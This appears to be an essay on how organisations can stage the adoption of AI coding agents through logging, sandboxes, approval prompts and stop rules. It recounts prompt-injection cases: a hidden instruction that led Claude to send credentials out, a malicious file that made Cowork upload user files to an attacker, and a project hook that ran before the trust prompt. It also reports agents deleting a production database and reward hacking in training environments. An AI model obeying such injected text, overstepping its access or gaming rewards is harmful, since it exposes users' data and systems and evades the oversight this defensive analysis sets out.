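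### What an organisation can't add afterwards

Anthropic could search old evaluation runs for break-ins because it had kept the transcripts. It can't do the same for the deleted jobs on its cluster because the record is missing, and later investment can't create it. An organisation that turns on telemetry in the same week as auto mode also has no baseline for how often runs went wrong before.

Logging early also takes little effort. An organisation can store the launch settings, tool names and results of every run before it has decided which workflows to allow or who will read the records. It can build alerts later and test them on the stored data.

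Engineers' settings also get harder to change with time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node program, which in practice allows almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

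Each of those rules probably removed a real annoyance when someone wrote it, and then stayed in the file. The legacy instructions that ai.rud.is describes had the same effect on Anthropic's cluster, where they switched off permission checks that Anthropic itself had written.

A control added late can override old settings if the harness enforces it. When an engineer enters auto mode, Claude Code ignores allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, so those commands go to the classifier. The rules stay in the settings file, though, and apply again when the engineer switches to another mode. An organisation that adds controls late therefore also has to find the old settings.

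### What catching up cost Anthropic

Anthropic's staff gave agents wide access faster than the company adapted its defences. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service had become routine, though the company would have refused to do so a year earlier.

In early April, Anthropic's security team started a company-wide effort to harden its defences. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, rotated some researchers out of model training, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had met them by early summer. If all 150 engineers spent two to three months on this, it took 25 to 38 years of engineering time, not counting the researchers' time or the product delays.

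The teams blocked outbound traffic from computing clusters by default, cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, retired old infrastructure configurations, and made unexpected behaviour on the company's machines visible in real time. Most of these measures are probably easier to build into a new cluster than to impose on one that hundreds of people already use.

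The effort shows that catching up can take a lot of work, but not that starting earlier would have taken less. If Anthropic had designed controls in 2024, when such agents barely existed, it might have had to rebuild those controls later. Internal agents were only part of the reason for the effort. The company also had a new model that well-resourced attackers might want to steal, and it was adding infrastructure quickly. Even with so many people working on the effort, it overlooked evaluations, especially those that third parties ran.

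Another Anthropic project from April offers an analogy from model training. Staff were creating reinforcement learning environments faster than the company could vet them, and a person had to decide on each one flagged by automated review. Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged over 10% of these environments for problems including broken tasks, misconfiguration and reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task. Once an owner fixed an environment, it had to pass a new certification before entering another training run. Human reviewers still dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, so some flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

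Agent workflows that engineers write themselves could create the same kind of backlog. Suppose they write 40 a month and a platform team can check 25. After a year, 180 are unchecked, and clearing them would take about seven more months even if nobody wrote a new one. Anthropic overhauled its system in about a month partly because it had owners test and fix their own environments.

A flawed workflow affects only the runs that use it, unlike a flawed training environment, which can change the model itself and so affect every later use of it. An organisation can usually switch off one bad workflow and leave the others running, so it may never need a complete freeze.

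### The case for experimenting first

An organisation that standardises its workflows in the first month is basing them mostly on guesses. Engineers learn which tasks suit agents by using them every day, and some of the most useful workflows may be ones that no platform team would have planned.

In *How Meta built the agentic infrastructure*, Zigler gives an example from James Everingham, who led developer infrastructure at Meta. The company began with an assistant inside the code editor, which helped junior engineers and some very senior ones but did little for those in between. Meta's leaders then asked how the company could stop freezing code changes every December. Without being ordered to, engineers built a tool that uses language models to score how likely a change is to crash production, and this let Meta drop the freeze. Engineers could also inspect, copy and extend one another's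 agents on an internal platform called DevMate, and agents eventually submitted half of all code changes.

At Meta, controls followed as agent use spread. Everingham says a company at that stage needs scoped access, session history, cost tracking and a way to restore earlier versions of an agent. He now runs guild.ai, which sells tools of this kind, so he has reason to praise both the experiments and the controls.

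Experiments can also reveal a need before a vendor meets it. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer called Kai, whose colleagues hated approving every action but whose company thought skipping permissions altogether was too dangerous. He built a prototype that sent sensitive actions to Slack for a person to review, and shelved it when auto mode came out.

In a paper on US policy, Anthropic warns that overly prescriptive rules could lock in particular designs before anyone knows which work best. The warning applies less strongly inside a company, because a template is much easier to change than a law. Still, most of the public skills that Han and colleagues tested had no measurable effect on results. A template written early could easily contain much useless advice, and engineers might keep following it for years.

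This is a good argument for delaying templates, but not for delaying records. Keeping logs doesn't commit an organisation to one workflow, and it needs them to learn which experiments worked. Limits on access are a harder case, because an engineer without production access can't discover a workflow that depends on it. The examples also come from companies whose experiments turned out well, whereas PocketOS lost its database for more than a day because of its agent.

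Salesforce takes a middle position and advises companies to build controls as they deploy the tools. Its engineers connect agents to other systems through a gateway that registers each tool, enforces permissions and keeps an audit trail. The engineers can still choose among coding tools and vetted configurations. This approach seems workable if the gateway is ready before the agents that need it.

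### Containment as an alternative

Sandboxes and narrow permissions reduce harm more directly than records do, as the three deletions showed. They work whether the agent makes a mistake, follows an attacker's instructions or carries out a foolish request.

An internal security exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 accidentally tested whether controls can follow autonomy. A researcher sent an employee a prompt that looked like routine work, and the employee pasted it into Claude Code. The prompt contained a hidden instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, and Claude followed it in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, a classifier that checks actions against the user's wishes had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only controls in the environment could have stopped Claude, by blocking the outgoing request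 or keeping the credentials file out of reach.

Logs may not even reveal such an attack afterwards. Anthropic points out that when malicious text causes an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

Containment can also make more autonomy practical. When Anthropic added a sandbox that let Claude Code write inside the project but denied network access by default, permission prompts fell by 84%. The company also publishes a container in which Claude Code can run unattended and without permission prompts.

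But a sandbox needs openings for the agent to be useful. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, ran in a virtual machine that could reach Anthropic's own API. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could give the agent an attacker's API key and have it upload the user's files to the attacker's account through that API, without breaking the machine's isolation. Anthropic fixed this by rejecting any key other than the one issued to that virtual machine.

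Isolation can also hide the agent's activity from the organisation. Customers' security teams found that their monitoring software couldn't track activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators export event logs from it, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring. An organisation that builds the sandbox first should therefore build the log export at the same time.

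The isolation also takes work to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability, and Anthropic notes that anything needing network or host access breaks it. Engineers who can't get a tool approved may go back to running agents on their laptops.

Most importantly for a software company, the code eventually has to leave the sandbox. Even if the agent that added retries to the online shop's payment code had worked in a sealed container, its change would still have reached customers through an ordinary release and charged them twice. Containment limits what an agent can do only during a run, so tests, review and release records have to deal with what the code does later.

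### Approval prompts and code review

On a small scale, an organisation might not need any other controls if a person approves every action and a colleague reviews every change. Salesforce found that manual oversight worked for small pilots but broke down once all of its engineers were using several tools.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. A perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of the requests were safe, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work, so they seem more willing to judge a proposal than a single command. However, they may reject a plan because it is a worse design, not because it is dangerous.

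Better evidence comes from the experiment in which auto mode's classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than paid human testers did. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, so requiring approval from both would hardly have been safer than using the classifier alone.

The testers worked in an unfamiliar test environment and knew someone was evaluating them, but not for what. An engineer whose real database was at risk might read more carefully, or might be more rushed.

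Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged in May and June 2026. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is consistent with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and Anthropic doesn't say what share of all sessions in each mode its pipeline flagged.

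Experienced users also rely less on manual approval. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study of millions of interactions. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Over the same range, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from about 5% to 9%.

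Anthropic thinks experienced users stop checking each step and intervene when something looks wrong. Some of the change could also come from cautious people giving up on the tool before their 750th session. Either way, users can interrupt an agent only while they are watching it, and they would be too late to stop an action like the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

People also seem to check less as tasks get harder. On Anthropic's public API, 87% of tool calls on simple tasks had some form of human oversight, compared with 67% on complex ones. Anthropic opposes requiring approval of every action, arguing that it adds friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company has an interest in selling agents that run for longer, but its data supports the point.

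Code review has a similar problem with attention. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, describes a 3,140-line pull request across 47 files that rewrites login, billing and customer onboarding together. Few reviewers could judge that carefully, and undoing one bad part would mean undoing everything. Thoughtworks also cites an industry review in which 61% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review, but it doesn't name the source or describe the sample. He and colleagues, whose data is firmer, found that people reviewed a smaller share of pull requests as output rose.

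Thoughtworks suggests that software should first check for missing tests and failed builds, and that people should decide only on matters with large consequences, such as a plan to edit several repositories at once. This division makes good use of people because users often reject plans but rarely reject commands. These checks don't cover actions that never appear in a pull request, so an organisation also needs limits on access.

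### A staged scheme

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber security agencies from five countries, tells organisations to anticipate what could go wrong and establish ongoing visibility. The directorate's summary recommends deploying agents incrementally and limiting them to low-risk tasks. *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, adds that the guidance calls for security controls from the outset. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports related Australian advice that autonomy should increase only as assurance measures mature.

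The agencies' advice to adopt gradually is expert opinion, and they don't present a trial comparing gradual adoption with faster adoption. The advice assumes that an organisation can choose how much autonomy its agents have. The essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defends that assumption, arguing that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision even as agents become more capable.

The scheme below combines the advice, the incidents and the experiments. No organisation has published a test of the whole scheme, and the numbers are starting points.

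| | Supervised use | Auto mode with the engineer nearby | Unattended work in a sandbox | Automatic merging of low-risk changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Launch settings, tool calls, approvals and results, on a server the agent can't alter | The same, plus commands and the classifier's refusals | The same, plus network requests and test results | The same, linked to the commit, the release and any later failure |
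| Template | Personal workflows; enforced deny rules and narrow credentials for everyone | A shared baseline that blocks bypass mode | A versioned template and a tested sandbox image | A fixed template version, required tests and a list of eligible changes |
| Monitoring coverage | A random sample of runs | Every action that could affect something outside the project | Every run, while it is in progress | Every run, plus a person's review of a random 5% of merges |
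| Stop rule | The engineer interrupts | Three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, return control to the engineer | Any attempt to leave the sandbox, or any loss of logging, ends the run | Four failures in a batch of 100 merges, or any loss of logging, turn automatic merging off |
| Evidence that permits the next stage | A month in which the logs contain every session the model gateway handled | 1,000 runs with no serious unrequested action, and alerts on deliberately planted bad runs | 300 changes that software would have merged, with no objection from a reviewer and no failure within 30 days | None; riskier changes keep a human reviewer |

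The sample sizes come from a rule of thumb. If nothing goes wrong in *n* independent runs, then with 95% confidence:

*true failure rate < about 3 ÷ n*

A thousand clean runs suggest a failure rate below 0.3%, and 300 clean changes suggest a rate below 1%. If three changes fail, the organisation needs about 775 changes in total to claim the same 1% limit. Many engineers using one template can produce that many runs or changes within days, so most of the wait will be for late failures to appear.

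Software collects the evidence for automatic merging by marking the changes it would have merged, while people still review all of them. If a reviewer finds a real fault, it counts as a failure even though it never reached production. Once automatic merging begins, the stop rule would be triggered in about 2% of batches if the true failure rate were 1%, and in about 74% if it were 5%.

The requirements for supervised use are based on incidents. Anthropic could not explain the deleted jobs because records were missing, and PocketOS lost its database because a token had too much power. The move to auto mode has the most data behind it, but nearly all of that data comes from auto mode's maker, which still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Anthropic's phishing exercise and the way isolation works both support sandboxing unattended work, but no study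 has compared harm with and without a sandbox in ordinary companies.

The template requirements have less support. Their main purpose is to let the organisation pool its runs, since shared instructions have shown little effect on success and there is almost no evidence on whether they affect safety. The monitoring requirements follow from sampling arithmetic. Claude Code already uses the limits of three and 20 refusals, but Anthropic hasn't published evidence that other numbers would work worse. In its July advice on agents in cyber defence, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends mechanisms to interrupt or halt agents but doesn't say when to use them.

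Automatic merging has the weakest evidence behind it. Meta was willing to rely on a software risk score to judge changes, but Zigler gives no failure rates for the changes approved this way.

Stages should apply to kinds of task rather than to whole teams. The same engineer might let agents merge corrections to documentation and still approve every step of a database migration. Kai now uses auto mode for all his own coding, but when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request for him, he switches back and checks each comment himself.

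A task's stage also shouldn't be permanent, because a new model may behave differently under the same template. Before switching models, the organisation should at least repeat the planted bad runs. If they expose a problem, it can move the affected tasks back a stage, much as OpenAI paused its long-running model and later restored limited access with new safeguards.

### Room for personal workflows

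An organisation can let engineers keep experimenting by giving them an area where a bad workflow can't do much damage. The area must contain copies of the code and invented customer data, but no production credentials. Agents in it can reach only the model gateway and a store of approved software packages. Inside those limits, an engineer could use any harness, write any instructions and even turn on bypass mode.

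The gateway should record every session, so the organisation can see what people are trying. It should also accept only credentials issued to the experimental area. Otherwise an agent could send the company's code to someone else's account through a permitted address, as happened with Cowork.

Code should leave the area only as a labelled pull request that goes through the usual tests and a person's review. When a personal workflow does well, its owner can offer it as a candidate template. The platform team can then give it to a random half of volunteers and compare their results with those from the current template before adopting it.

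Engineers will also want to copy one another's workflows, and workflow files need the same care as any other software. Researchers reported to Anthropic that a repository's settings file could run a hook as soon as someone opened the project, before Claude Code asked whether to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed this by making the hook wait for the user's answer, but a user who trusts the colleague who shared the project will say yes. Opening a borrowed workflow in the experimental area first would limit the damage if it is malicious or careless.

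Engineers can't validate some workflows on synthetic data. For example, an agent that investigates live failures needs access to the production logs. Its engineer could start by giving the agent a credential that can only read those logs and approving each action by hand.

Every personal workflow should also have an expiry date, perhaps 90 days after someone last confirmed that it still needs its permissions. The engineer could renew it with one click if the settings still made sense. If the old instructions on Anthropic's cluster had expired this way, someone would have had to decide whether agents there should still start subagents without permission checks.
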